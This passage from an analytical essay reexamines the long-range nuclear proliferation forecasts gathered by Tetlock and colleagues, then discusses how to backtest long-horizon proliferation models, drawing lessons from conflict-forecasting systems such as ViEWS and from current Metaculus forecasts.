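The experts had the least skill at the shortest horizon because almost nothing happened within five years. The only event was Pakistan's 1998 test, which counted for the forecasts made in 1997. A forecaster who gave every candidate the base rate of 2.4% would have had a squared error of 0.95 on Pakistan and almost none on the others. The experts' error on Pakistan averaged about 0.25, which improved their score over the forty-two questions by about 0.017. But they also gave scattered probabilities to states that did nothing, which worsened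 it by about 0.012. The net gain of about 0.005 is too small to show up in the rounded scores.

Two of the four events at ten years, India's and Pakistan's tests of May 1998, happened close to the deadline. They fell within ten years of the 1988 forecasts only if the forecasters answered after May 1988 or had until the end of 1998.

The base rate had the benefit of hindsight here, because Tetlock and colleagues calculated it from what actually happened.

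The experts distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. At five, ten and twenty-five years, they gave average probabilities of 58%, 62% and 72% to events that happened, and 3%, 4% and 9% to events that didn't. The generalists gave 38%, 44% and 52% to events that happened, and 5%, 6% and 13% to events that didn't.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, reports that the experts' AUC barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. It also reports that a government acting whenever an expert's five-year probability reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms for 4% of non-events. However, Pakistan was the only event to catch, so the 82% means that nine of the eleven experts gave it a probability of at least 30%.

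### Hits and false alarms

Tetlock and colleagues also counted how often each group's forecasts were on the right side of 50%, over all three horizons. They report a false-positive rate of 23% for the experts and 45% for the generalists, by which they mean the share of forecasts above 50% that turned out wrong. The term usually means the share of non-events that were given a forecast above 50%, and by that measure the two groups were nearly equal. The table leaves out forecasts of exactly 50%, as Tetlock and colleagues did.

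| | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 15 of 66 (23%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Non-events given more than 50% | 15 of 789 (1.9%) | 37 of 1,683 (2.2%) |
| Events given more than 50% | 51 of 69 (74%) | 46 of 111 (41%) |

The two groups differ most in the last row, where the experts were much more willing to say that India, Pakistan and North Korea would probably test. The generalists gave exactly 50% in 49 of their 160 forecasts for events that happened, compared with 6 of 75 for the experts.

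The non-experts raised false alarms almost as rarely as the experts did, which makes one explanation of the experts' success less convincing. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, thinks that non-experts overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, and cites their high false-positive rate. Always answering "no" would have been right on 92% of the experts' forecasts and 94% of the generalists', while the experts were actually right 96% of the time and the generalists 94%. This makes it less encouraging than Poast suggests that the forecasters classified over 90% of cases correctly.

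Tetlock and colleagues summarize a similar explanation from Solingen, who suspects that the generalists thought like neorealists. Neorealists expect states to seek their own weapons because they can't rely on anyone else to protect them, so they would worry about any capable state with a dangerous neighbor. In the 25-year forecasts, the generalists did give higher probabilities than the experts to Saudi Arabia (14% against 6%), Japan (10% against 5%) and Taiwan (7% against 1%), though not to Germany or Iran. But neorealists should also have given high probabilities to India and Pakistan, which had fought several wars, and the generalists gave them only 54% and 51%. The generalists' probabilities were closer to 50% than the experts' for nearly every country, which looks more like a lack of knowledge than a wrong theory.

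### Averaging the forecasters

When several people forecast the same event, we can split their average squared error into two parts. If $p_j$ is the probability from forecaster $j$, $\bar p$ is the average of all $n$ probabilities, and $o$ is the outcome,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j-o)^2 = (\bar p-o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p_j-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the individuals' average error. The right side is the error of their average forecast plus the amount by which they disagree. Averaging removes the disagreement, so the average forecast can't have a worse Brier score than the individuals' average, and it helps more when they disagree more. The experts' twenty-five-year forecasts for Pakistan averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Their individual squared errors averaged about 0.16, but the squared error of their average forecast was 0.08.

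In the full data, averaging forecasts improved accuracy most at twenty-five years, and each extra forecaster helped less than the one before. The averages were also more accurate than most of the individual forecasters included in them, which does not necessarily follow from the formula. A government that wants a long-range forecast should probably ask several experts rather than look for the best one.

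Tetlock and colleagues also tried the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator, a more elaborate method that estimates how much each forecaster knows that the others don't. It did best at five and ten years, and plain averaging was slightly better at twenty-five. They suggest that experts have different useful information about the near future, but that their forecasts of the distant future differ mostly because of random error. That may be right, but they started the aggregator from the true base rate for each horizon. Plain averaging didn't use those rates, so it is hard to know how much of the aggregator's lead came from hindsight.

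### Border changes

The 1997 group also estimated the probabilities of forty border changes, including secessions and transfers of territory between states. Nine had happened by 2022. Nine of the thirty-four forecasters specialized in such disputes. Their Brier scores at five, ten and twenty-five years were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.15, the same as the non-specialists' scores. Both groups beat the base rate, which scored 0.09, 0.11 and 0.17, but their improvement over it had fallen to about 12% at twenty-five years. For changes that happened, the specialists gave lower probabilities than the non-specialists at every horizon.

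Tetlock and colleagues think that expertise helped with proliferation because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while borders change for many different reasons. The commentator Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that hardly anyone is an expert on secession in all of Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Canada and Spain. A specialist in border disputes may have lacked expertise on most of the forty questions.

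The last explanation is the simplest, and it would also apply to proliferation if the list of suspected states were longer and less familiar. Two topics are too few to show which explanation is right. Engineering is an unlikely explanation, though, because two of the three states that tested had already solved the engineering problems.

### How much rests on three states

Tetlock and colleagues tested the experts' lead by comparing them with the generalists on 126 pairs of candidate and period (42 questions at three horizons). Luck seems very unlikely to explain the lead over the generalists (p < .001), and the lead over the base rate was also significant (p = .02).

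These statistical tests wrongly treat the 126 pairs as independent. A state that tests a nuclear device within five years has also tested one within ten and twenty-five, so Pakistan's 1998 tests count five times. All ten positive outcomes come from three states, and seven of them come from India and Pakistan, which tested in the same month. Pakistan was responding to India, so the ten outcomes represent only two episodes, one in South Asia and one in North Korea.

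The experts' lead over the generalists was 0.40 standard deviations. If all 126 cases were independent, the t-statistic would be $0.40\sqrt{126} \approx 4.5$. But there were only 23 different candidates, and with 23 independent cases the t-statistic would be about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance. For the lead over the base rate, 0.22 standard deviations, it would fall from about 2.4 to about 1.1, which could easily be luck. The right number of cases is somewhere between 23 and 126, so these figures give only a rough range.

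The log score makes the dependence on a few events easier to see. Suppose that a forecaster at ten years gave each of the four events the experts' average of 62% and each of the thirty-eight non-events their average of 4%. Compared with someone who gave every candidate 10%, her total advantage is

$$4\ln\frac{0.62}{0.10} + 38\ln\frac{0.96}{0.90} \approx 7.3 + 2.5 = 9.8.$$

The four events supply about three quarters of it. India and Pakistan alone supply more than half.

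The choice of candidate states also affects forecasters' scores. Tetlock picked states that had a nuclear program, had once had one, or could plausibly build a bomb. This excluded Iceland and Fiji but included Sweden, Brazil and South Africa, which had all given up their nuclear ambitions by the mid-1990s. A forecaster could do considerably better than the base rate just by assigning such states a probability of zero.

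A forecaster who gave 50% to the six states that had or seemed to have active programs (India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya) and 0% to every other state would have had a Brier score of 0.065 at both ten and twenty-five years, which is surprisingly good for such a simple rule. The experts' 0.03 at ten years is much better, so they must have known more than which states had programs. Their 0.05 at twenty-five years is only a little better. The rule benefits from some hindsight, since nobody wrote it down in 1988, but it is a fairer comparison than a base rate that gives Pakistan and Sweden the same probability.

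### Iran with a bomb, and India without a test

To test whether the experts' lead over the generalists depended on how history happened to turn out, Tetlock's team asked colleagues in 2022 which outcomes could plausibly have gone the other way. The colleagues considered a different outcome moderately plausible only for Iran. The team then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear state between 2008 and 2022. The experts' lead grew from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because their twenty-five-year forecasts had given Iran a 52% chance and the generalists' had given it 46%. When the team added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead shrank to 0.36.

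This test answers the objection that the experts were lucky about Iran. They were unlucky, since Iran accounts for nearly a third of their total error at twenty-five years. But the test is easy, because changing the outcome of a forecast close to 50% makes little difference to its score. The next table applies a harder test to the twenty-five-year forecasts by taking away events that the experts thought likely. It uses the averages and standard deviations that Tetlock and colleagues give for each state. The base rate in each row matches that row's events.

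| History | Experts | Generalists | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Iran also tests by 2013 | 0.048 | 0.087 | 0.139 |
| Iran, Iraq and Saudi Arabia also test by 2013 | 0.103 | 0.122 | 0.193 |
| India and Pakistan never test | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.045 |

If India and Pakistan had not tested, the experts would have done barely better than the generalists, and both would have done much worse than the base rate. The study might also have left out proliferation, because Tetlock and colleagues used only topics on which at least 5% of cases changed over twenty-five years. With North Korea as the only event, the figure would have been 2 in 42, or 4.8%. If they applied the rule to actual outcomes, it would have excluded proliferation in a scenario where the experts did poorly.

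A different result in India's 1998 election could have delayed the nuclear tests, but another government might well have tested before the 25-year forecasts ended in 2013 and 2022. The experts' 75% forecast for India seems reasonable even if the tests were not inevitable. But we can't learn much from a single outcome about whether 75% was right.

### Fifty and a hundred years

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how accurate such forecasts would be at much longer horizons. They fitted a curve to the Brier scores at the three horizons and extended it:

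$$\text{Brier}(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the horizon in years, $\alpha$ is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the score worsens. On this curve, the proliferation experts would easily beat a forecaster who always says 50%, even after a hundred years. The border forecasters would do no better than that forecaster after a little over fifty years.

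Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when events are rare. A forecaster who gave every proliferation candidate 0% would do better as long as fewer than a quarter of them had tested, and only 12% of the cases had changed after twenty-five years. If the same rate continued, 22% would have changed after fifty years and 40% after a hundred. Forecasting those base rates would score about 0.17 and 0.24, still better than 0.25, without any knowledge of individual states.

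Nobody has observed a score beyond twenty-five years. A curve through the experts' three rounded scores gives about 0.07 at fifty years, which would also beat the base rate, but many other curves would fit three points, and the points aren't independent because they depend on the same few tests. The forecasters also gave no fifty-year probabilities for proliferation, so the extrapolated score doesn't apply to any real forecasts. They gave fifty-year probabilities only for nuclear war, on which the experts (29%) and the generalists (30%) nearly agreed.

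### Skeptics and optimists

People who doubt long-range forecasting usually argue that small accidents can change the course of history. Collins's *Why prediction is pointless* quotes Tetlock's account of one version of this argument, in which a technology can beat a better rival by gaining a decisive early advantage. Someone comparing the two beforehand would have no good way to tell which would win. An election in India, or the appointment of a capable general to run China's bomb project, could matter in much the same way.

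Optimists, whom Tetlock calls meliorists, reply that a forecaster doesn't have to predict the accident. A structural engineer can tell you which houses are at risk of sliding down a hill, and how fast the risk rises, without knowing the day it will happen. The 1997 forecasters didn't need to know who would win India's next election to see that Pakistan was much more likely to test than Turkey. This seems to describe accurately what the experts did.

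Skeptics can also say that the experts were lucky, and that anyone could have dismissed Brazil and Sweden. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the experts still scored better than the generalists when the comparison is limited to hard cases, defined as the three states that tested. That answer is weak, because the highest probability always scores best on those three states, and someone who gave every country 90% would have outscored them all. Their other comparisons are better because they add states that did not test, either Iran alone or Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

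A fairer way to select the hard cases is to disregard the outcomes and use the five states to which both groups gave a probability of more than a third at twenty-five years: India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. On these, the experts' skill over the base rate was about 20% and the generalists' was about −15%, which suggests that the experts knew something about the hard cases. But the experts' skill on the full list was about 50%, so much of it came from the easy ones.

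The optimists' most interesting evidence is an explanation that one forecaster wrote in 1997. The forecaster thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and that Israel and the United States would make it hard for anyone in the Middle East to build a bomb. North Korea tested a bomb nine years later. This forecast is harder to attribute to luck than a single accurate number, because the reasons were also right. Tetlock and colleagues chose the example after they knew the outcome, but they say that the experts' forecasts mostly followed the same pattern.

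Another criticism is that scores like these reward people for ignoring disasters. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment fails to reflect the risk of rare extreme events, and that forecasting tournaments don't fit with the methods for assessing that risk. They were responding to a different article by Tetlock, but the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war illustrate the problem. The experts put the chance of nuclear war within twenty-five years at 11%, and the generalists at 18%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. Had there been one, they would have scored worse, but the difference in scores would have been trivial compared with the harm caused by the war.

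Poast objects to yes-or-no forecasts altogether, because good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, yet many people count his prediction as a failure. Similarly, a government would learn more from a forecast of how sanctions would change Iran's chances of getting a bomb than from a single probability. Tetlock and colleagues largely accept this argument.

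The two camps could argue about the 1988 and 1997 forecasts indefinitely, since one can call the proliferation result a fluke and the other can blame the border result on poor working conditions. Tetlock and his co-authors want them to bet on the results of new studies instead. They acknowledge that their own studies had few forecasters, a crude measure of expertise, a coarse scale and hurried answers. Better methods could fix all of these faults, but not the shortage of cases, since only three new states declared themselves nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022.

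## Testing longer horizons on past data

A researcher can test a method of forecasting twenty-five years ahead by giving a model only the information that existed in 1970, having it forecast the years to 1995, and checking the forecasts against what happened. This backtest can show how quickly the model's skill declines as the horizon lengthens, although it can't add to the small number of states that have acquired a bomb. The published proliferation models don't include such a test for horizons beyond about a year.

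### A rolling-origin test

A rolling-origin test repeats the backtest from many starting dates. For nuclear weapons it could run as follows.

1. Define the event, the rule for dating it, and the candidate states. The event might be acquisition by Jo and Gartzke's dates, and the candidates might be all states that had a reactor but no weapon.
2. Choose an origin, say the end of 1970.
3. Freeze the data at that date by deleting everything that outsiders learned later.
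4. Fit the model to the frozen data.
5. Forecast each candidate's chance of acquiring a weapon within 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 years.
6. Score the forecasts, and score a baseline that uses the same frozen data.
7. Move the origin to the end of 1971 and repeat steps 3 to 6, until no outcomes are left to score.
8. Plot skill against horizon, with a range of uncertainty around each point.

The achievable horizon is the longest one at which the whole range stays above zero.

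Step 4 is easy to get wrong. A model that forecasts ten years ahead has to learn from cases in which the ten years are already over. At the end of 1970, that means cases dated 1960 or earlier, because nobody yet knew how the ten years after 1961 would turn out. In *Product Progression*, Albora, Pietronero and colleagues (2021) followed this rule when they tested whether models can predict which new products a country will export. To forecast exports in 2018 from those of 2013, they trained their models only on exports up to 2013, pairing each year's exports with those five years later.

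With outcomes known to the end of 2025, one-year forecasts can be tested from any origin up to 2024, but 25-year forecasts only from origins up to 2000. If a model does better at one year than at 25, the reason may be that recent decades were easier to predict. Researchers can check this by comparing all the horizons on the same origins, 1970 to 2000.

The baseline shouldn't use hindsight either. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, five states followed the United States in acquiring nuclear weapons in the twenty-five years to 1970, so a forecaster might have expected five more by 1995. Only three did. With forty candidates, she would have given each a 12.5% chance, for a Brier score of 0.072. Giving each the actual rate of 7.5% would have scored 0.069. The difference is small, but a model that scored 0.069 would have 3% skill against the 12.5% baseline and none against the 7.5% baseline.

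### One model per horizon, or one model repeated

A researcher can make a 25-year forecast by fitting a model directly to what happened over past 25-year periods, or by fitting a one-year model and running it 25 times, feeding each year's result into the next. The second method also requires forecasts of the predictors, such as which allies a state will have in 2040.

Suppose, again with invented rates, that a state has a 0.5% chance each year of starting a program while it has a protector and a 2% chance after losing one. Each year it has a 3% chance of losing its protector. A repeated model that assumes the alliance will last gives a 12% chance of a program within twenty-five years. A model that also simulates the alliance gives 20%. Both give 0.5% for the first year, so a one-year test would not show which to trust.

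The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which forecasts armed conflict up to 36 months ahead, has used both methods. In the repeated version, which Hegre, Allansson and colleagues describe in *ViEWS*, the program calculates each country's chance of conflict in the coming month, uses that chance to draw an outcome at random, updates the country's conflict history, and moves on to the next month. Hegre and colleagues assumed that most other predictors would stay the same over the three years, which they admit may make future conflict look more constant than it will be.

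They also fitted separate models for each of the 36 months. In *ViEWS2020*, an update of the system, Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2020) judged separate training "clearly preferable" for forecasting the full three years. The most useful predictors changed with the horizon. A model with a detailed record of past violence was among the most important at one and six months, but the most important at 36 months was a model of slow-moving social and economic conditions such as poverty and health.

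The best predictors of proliferation might shift similarly, from suspicious purchases at one year to rivalries and alliances at ten. But fitting a separate model for each horizon requires cases whose outcomes are already known, and there are hardly any at long horizons. A 25-year model fitted in 1975 could use only cases from 1950 or earlier, when two states had the bomb, while a one-year model applied repeatedly could use every year up to 1974. Separate models can also contradict one another, for instance by giving a state a higher chance of getting a bomb within five years than within ten. It would probably be best to fit separate models for horizons up to ten years, use a repeated one-year model with simulated predictors for twenty-five, and compare the two methods at ten.

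### How a backtest can flatter a model

A backtest overstates a model's skill if the forecast uses information from after the origin (leakage) or if the test is easier than the real task.

Random splits, like the one Kim and colleagues used, cause leakage because they put some years of a weapons program in the training data and other years in the test data. Splitting the data at a date prevents this. A stricter check also leaves the state being forecast out of the training data, so that a model has to forecast Pakistan after 1970, for example, from what other states did before 1970.

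Leaving a country out of the training data can even improve its forecasts. Albora and colleagues trained an export-forecasting model on 156 countries, tested it on the other 13, and repeated this until they had tested all 169. This raised the model's scores for new exports, two of them by more than 10%, but their other leading model got worse. They think that a model trained on a country's past tends to identify the country and predict more of the same, instead of learning which products go together. A real forecaster would also know Pakistan's history, so leaving it out is better as an extra check than as the main test.

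Splitting the data by date doesn't help if they contain facts that nobody outside the program knew at the time. A model forecasting from 1985 with Jo and Gartzke's dates would treat South Africa as a nuclear state, although South Africa didn't admit it had built nuclear weapons until 1993. Researchers can prevent this by recording both when each fact occurred and when outsiders learned of it, and giving the model only the facts that outsiders knew by the forecast date. Declassified intelligence estimates could supply many of the dates when outsiders learned something. For a forecast from the end of 1964, for example, the data would include the CIA's mistaken view that Israel had probably decided against a bomb.

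Researchers should score forecasts against the best outcome dates available today, not those accepted at the time, because the forecasts were about what would really happen. They could also run the whole test with both the inputs known at the time and the corrected inputs. The difference in scores would show how much of a model's skill depends on detecting secret programs.

ViEWS has a milder version of this problem. It uses provisional reports of recent violence, which its data supplier replaces with checked figures after the end of the year. In one published forecast, a reporting error raised the predicted risk in Ghana. A backtest that used the checked figures would not have included that error, so it would have made the system look slightly better than it was. Corrections to the record of nuclear programs can take decades.

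Economists also revise their figures. Today's estimates of China's 1965 income are later reconstructions, and experts who rate how democratic a country was in 1965 often know what happened there afterward. It is safest to take figures from yearbooks published before the forecast origin. If there are none, researchers can sort states into broad income groups, since revisions seldom move a state from one group to another. They can also alter the figures by the size of a typical revision and see whether the results hold.

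Choosing predictors with hindsight is harder to prevent. Bell's thirty-one variables come from earlier studies of the same few programs that a backtest would use. A researcher who includes having a nuclear-armed rival as a predictor because it fits Pakistan's case will predict Pakistan's program well, however carefully she splits the data. She could use only predictors that someone had proposed in print before the forecast origin, or have an algorithm choose from a long list using the frozen data. Neither remedy is complete, because she still decides which predictors to consider.

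The ViEWS team guards against a related problem by dividing its data into three periods. It fits models on the first, adjusts their settings and weights on the second, and scores them on the third. But Hegre and colleagues also used the third period to decide which models to drop. Every country-level model passed, so this probably had little effect on the country-level results. In a proliferation test with only three or four events, dropping one model because it missed Pakistan could completely change the result.

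Researchers can also distort a test by discarding cases in which nothing happened. Herlé (2023), in *Catching the trigger?*, forecast military disputes between pairs of states month by month. Because peaceful months far outnumber the others, he discarded enough of them to make conflicts half of his 9,736 cases. He lists the balanced test set among the study's main limitations. If a model caught 80% of conflicts and raised false alarms in 10% of peaceful cases, 89% of its alarms would be correct on a balanced test set. Fewer than 1% would be correct if one case in a thousand were a conflict.

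Removing some peaceful cases from the training data does less harm than removing them from the test data, provided that researchers correct the probabilities afterwards, as Hegre and colleagues do. The test data should include every candidate state, even those that were never likely to build a bomb.

A model can also score well by predicting that things will stay as they are. In the export data, a country that competitively exported a product had about a 64% chance of still doing so five years later, while one that didn't had about a 5% chance of having started. Albora and colleagues' models were good at predicting all exports but poor at predicting new ones. Of the ten new products they rated most likely for a country, fewer than one appeared on average. The best model was right about new exports 97.8% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 99.4% of the time. Herlé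 found the same difference in his data on disputes between states. His models predicted well whether two states would be in a dispute, but predicted when one would begin too poorly for early warning.

A proliferation test should therefore drop a state from the candidates once it has entered the stage being predicted, and report program starts separately from acquisitions. It also needs a rule for states like India, which started a program twice according to Jo and Gartzke's dates.

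### Fifty-five years of evidence

None of these remedies adds historical data. The table splits the years from 1971 to 2025 into non-overlapping windows and shows how many include a state acquiring a nuclear weapon, based on Jo and Gartzke's dates and North Korea's 2006 test. The ten-year and 25-year windows do not cover the last five years.

| Length of window | Separate windows | Windows with an acquisition |
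|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55 | 4 |
| 5 years | 11 | 3 |
| 10 years | 5 | 3 |
| 25 years | 2 | 2 |

At least one country acquired nuclear weapons in each of the two 25-year windows, so the record since 1970 has no example of a window that long without proliferation.

Moving the origin forward one year at a time gives many more windows, 46 of ten years and 31 of 25 years, but neighboring 25-year windows share 24 years. Pakistan's acquisition in 1987 falls inside 17 of the 31 longer windows, so a model that gave Pakistan a high probability in 1970 and never changed it would be right 17 times about a single event.

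The overlapping windows add little information. Suppose each year's events are independent of every other year's, and we want to estimate the average number of acquisitions per window. The 46 overlapping ten-year windows then give about as much information as five separate ones. The 31 overlapping 25-year windows give as much as about 1.7 separate ones, which is less than the two separate windows give, because they count the years in the middle 25 times but 1971 and 2025 only once.

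Overlapping windows are still useful because they show whether a model raises its forecast as evidence of a program builds up, and they keep the result from depending on whether the first window starts in 1970 or 1973. But it is a mistake to calculate the uncertainty as if the windows didn't overlap.

A common way to calculate it is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new sample at random from her cases, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the skill. After thousands of draws, the spread of the results shows how much the score depends on particular cases. If she draws individual forecasts, the chance that a sample omits all seventeen of Pakistan's successes is about one in 24 million. If she instead draws whole states from a list of forty, Pakistan will be missing from 36% of her samples, and she will see the model's skill without it.

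Hegre and colleagues tested whether a component model made ViEWS's forecasts worse by drawing 100,000 samples of individual forecasts paired with their outcomes. This method probably understates the uncertainty, since a war in one month usually continues into the next, but they had many conflicts to draw from. With only four nuclear acquisitions, the same method would make a model that was right by luck look reliable.

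Even whole states may be too small a unit to resample. India and Pakistan reacted to each other, so it would be safer to draw them together. When testing acquisitions, researchers might draw individual programs for states that have had two. But resampling can't show how much a model depends on the end of the Cold War, which affected every state and happened only once. For the 25-year horizon, publishing the scores for the two separate periods side by side would be more informative.

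### Why precision can rise with the horizon

In one test, Albora and colleagues trained a model on data up to 2008 and compared its forecasts with actual exports in each year from 2009 to 2018. The model's precision on new exports, meaning the share of its positive predictions that came true, rose as the horizon lengthened. This happened because countries had more time to start exporting the predicted products, not because the model was better at forecasting further ahead. Countries also had more time to start exporting products the model had predicted they wouldn't, so the share of its negative predictions that came true fell. When the task was to predict all exports, old and new, every score got worse as the horizon lengthened.

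The same would happen to a watch list of possible nuclear states. Suppose states on the list have a 4% chance of acquiring a weapon each year and other states have a 1% chance.

| Horizon | Listed states that get a weapon (precision) | Other states that don't | Ratio of the two groups' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 99% | 4.0 |
| 5 years | 18% | 95% | 3.8 |
| 10 years | 34% | 90% | 3.5 |
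| 25 years | 64% | 78% | 2.9 |

Precision rises sixteenfold as the horizon lengthens, but being on the list becomes a weaker indicator of a state's relative risk. Precision would rise even if the list had no predictive value. If someone drew names at random from states that each had a 1% chance per year of acquiring a weapon, 1% of them would have one after one year and 22% after twenty-five.

The Brier score, by contrast, can make a forecaster look worse at longer horizons even when she understands the states equally well. If she gives each state with a 1% annual chance exactly the right probability, she scores 0.010 over one year and 0.173 over twenty-five, because an event with a 22% chance is harder to predict than one with a 1% chance.

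Each horizon therefore needs its own baseline. A ten-year forecast should be compared with the ten-year base rate, preferably calculated separately for states with and without programs. That distinction alone was enough for the simple six-state rule to do surprisingly well on Tetlock's questions.

### Three years ahead in civil conflict

Forecasters of civil conflict already use many of these methods. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run ViEWS, which began publishing monthly forecasts in 2018, at first only for Africa. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the system predicts the number of deaths in each country and in areas of 55 by 55 km across Africa and the Middle East. Uppsala University's *VIEWS* describes the country forecasts as global.

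In the first evaluation, Hegre and colleagues used data through 2014 to forecast which African countries would have conflict in each month from 2015 to 2017. The AUC fell from about 0.98 in the first six months to about 0.95 in the second and third years. They gave more weight to the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from well over 0.90 to about 0.80. This score measures how well a model identifies conflicts with few false alarms, and it ignores correct predictions of peace. They concluded that forecasting three years ahead was "fully within reach".

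Much of this accuracy came from the tendency of wars to continue. A baseline that used only how often each country had been in conflict had an AUC of 0.82. Adding recent violence raised it to 0.94, and the full system of twenty-four models reached 0.96. On the Brier score, the full system did worse than the baseline with recent violence added (0.093 compared with 0.066). Hegre and colleagues suggest that the Brier score may penalize confident forecasts too much, but it penalizes them heavily only when they are wrong. They also concede that forecasting new conflicts was not the system's main strength.

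The 2020 update compared the published forecasts with what had happened since. Over the eighteen months to December 2019, the forecasts were roughly as good as the backtest had indicated. This is encouraging for backtesting in general, because the forecasters could not have known these outcomes. But the comparison reached only eighteen months ahead, half the full horizon, and at that distance it relied on a single set of forecasts.

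Later work suggests that conflict forecasts need little data beyond past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that a model using only past violence beat the best version of ViEWS over the first three months and was only marginally worse over all thirty-six. Its AUC was 0.93 but its average precision was 0.27, which shows that a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) reports still better results from a neural network that also uses only past conflict. He suggests that recent deaths may stand in for causes that nobody measures well, such as a sudden breakdown of local authority.

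Researchers disagree about how far ahead conflict is predictable, partly because they are predicting different things. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a model from four origins against ViEWS forecasts made in real time. It uses a six-month horizon because twelve months "likely exceeds" the limits of reliable dynamic prediction. The model predicts how the number of deaths in a small area will rise and fall, which is much harder than predicting that a country at war will still be at war. In PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, the competing models predicted changes in deaths better than a baseline did, so these changes are somewhat predictable months ahead, but the models' accuracy probably has a ceiling.

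### An instability model that lost accuracy

The Political Instability Task Force, an American research project, aimed to forecast political crises two years ahead. Its best-known model, which Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, used only a few variables, mainly a country's political institutions, and was right more than 80% of the time. Hegre and colleagues say a key insight of the project was that such simple models did as well as complex ones.

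Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020), in *The Future Is a Moving Target*, tested the model again over a longer period. The model's accuracy varied a great deal over time. It was highest in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their out-of-sample test, and relatively poor in later years. The Arab uprisings that began in 2010 did not fully explain the decline.

Goldstone and colleagues properly tested the model on years they had not used to fit it, but those years fell in a favorable decade. If they had moved the forecast origin through several decades, they would probably have seen the variation before anyone relied on the model.

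A proliferation model could easily fail in the same way. A model fitted to Hymans's seven early programs, all of which succeeded, would have far overestimated the later programs' chances of success, and a test on data from the 1960s would not have revealed the error.

### From wars to weapons programs

Proliferation researchers could adopt most of ViEWS's procedures now. They could fit separate models for short and medium horizons, keep a dated copy of every forecast, and report performance on new programs separately. Slow-moving conditions may also matter more as the horizon lengthens, as they did for ViEWS.

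Proliferation forecasts can't be tested on a sample as large as the one ViEWS uses, because the world has had only four new nuclear states since 1970. ViEWS scores each of its horizons on thirty-six months of data from dozens of countries, many of them at war. Albora and colleagues had 2,561 new exports in a single test year.

The best predictor of war, recent fighting, doesn't carry over to proliferation either, because a state that has never had a weapons program has no comparable history for a model to use. Past programs may help predict whether Sweden or South Korea will try again, but there are few second attempts to learn from. Researchers also usually get reports of battle deaths within weeks, whereas South Africa kept its bomb officially secret for over a decade.

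ViEWS also forecasts at most three years ahead, whereas even the early nuclear weapons programs took about seven years on average. The gradual fall in its AUC over three years doesn't show how much it would fall over ten, by which time many of the governments involved will have changed.

Program starts are more promising to test than acquisitions because there have been about twice as many. A rolling-origin test of program starts at five and ten years, using only what outsiders knew at the time, is feasible and would provide much better evidence than any model has now. It could probably expose a bad ten-year model, but confirming a good one would be harder because there are only five separate decades to test. At twenty-five years there are only two separate periods, so the exercise would be closer to a pair of case studies than to a statistical test.

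## Testing longer horizons with forecasts made now

A forecast published today can't contain leaked information about the next ten years, so it is a cleaner test than any backtest. The drawback is that new cases accumulate slowly. Three states first declared themselves nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022, and at that pace twenty more would take about 227 years.

A convincing test needs roughly that many. Suppose a simple rule produces a watch list that includes 30% of the states that go on to test a weapon, and a skilled forecaster's list of the same length includes 60%. The forecaster passes if she names so many of these states that the simple rule would have less than a 5% chance of naming at least as many.

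| New nuclear states | Years at the 1988–2022 pace | Number she has to name | Chance that she passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 57 | 4 | 34% |
| 10 | 113 | 6 | 63% |
| 20 | 227 | 10 | 87% |

With three events, she has to name all of them, and she will usually fail even though she is twice as good as the rule. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, but India's and Pakistan's tests were not. But probabilities carry more information than a list of names, so a forecaster who is confident and right could show her skill with fewer events.

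### Forecasts already on record

NMorrison's (2023) question *Will a new nuclear-armed state emerge before 2030?* has been open since March 2023 on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. A copy with the same title on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, includes the question's rule, which requires credible evidence that a country has "developed and tested" a weapon.

The Metaculus forecast was 55% in both November 2025 and June 2026, although a second war with Iran began in between. The number of forecasters rose only from 61 to 63, so the forecast may have stayed the same because few forecasters updated their predictions.

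The table gives the most recent values found for this and related questions. The June 2026 figures come from a page for Metaculus' *10 or More Nuclear-Armed States by 2035?*, and the forecasts for Iran from a question by rcloud (2020), in *Will Iran possess a nuclear weapon before 2030?* The figures for Saudi Arabia and South Korea are from Metaculus' *Will these countries get a nuclear weapon before 2035?*

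| Event | Probability | Forecasters | Date of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new nuclear-armed state before 2030 | 55% | 63 | June 2026 |
| Exactly nine nuclear states in 2030 | 50% | 47 | June 2026 |
| Ten or more nuclear states by 2035 | 80% | 74 | June 2026 |
| Iran has a weapon before 2030 | 27% | 623 | November 2025 |
| Iran has a weapon before 2041 | 75% | 123 | November 2025 |
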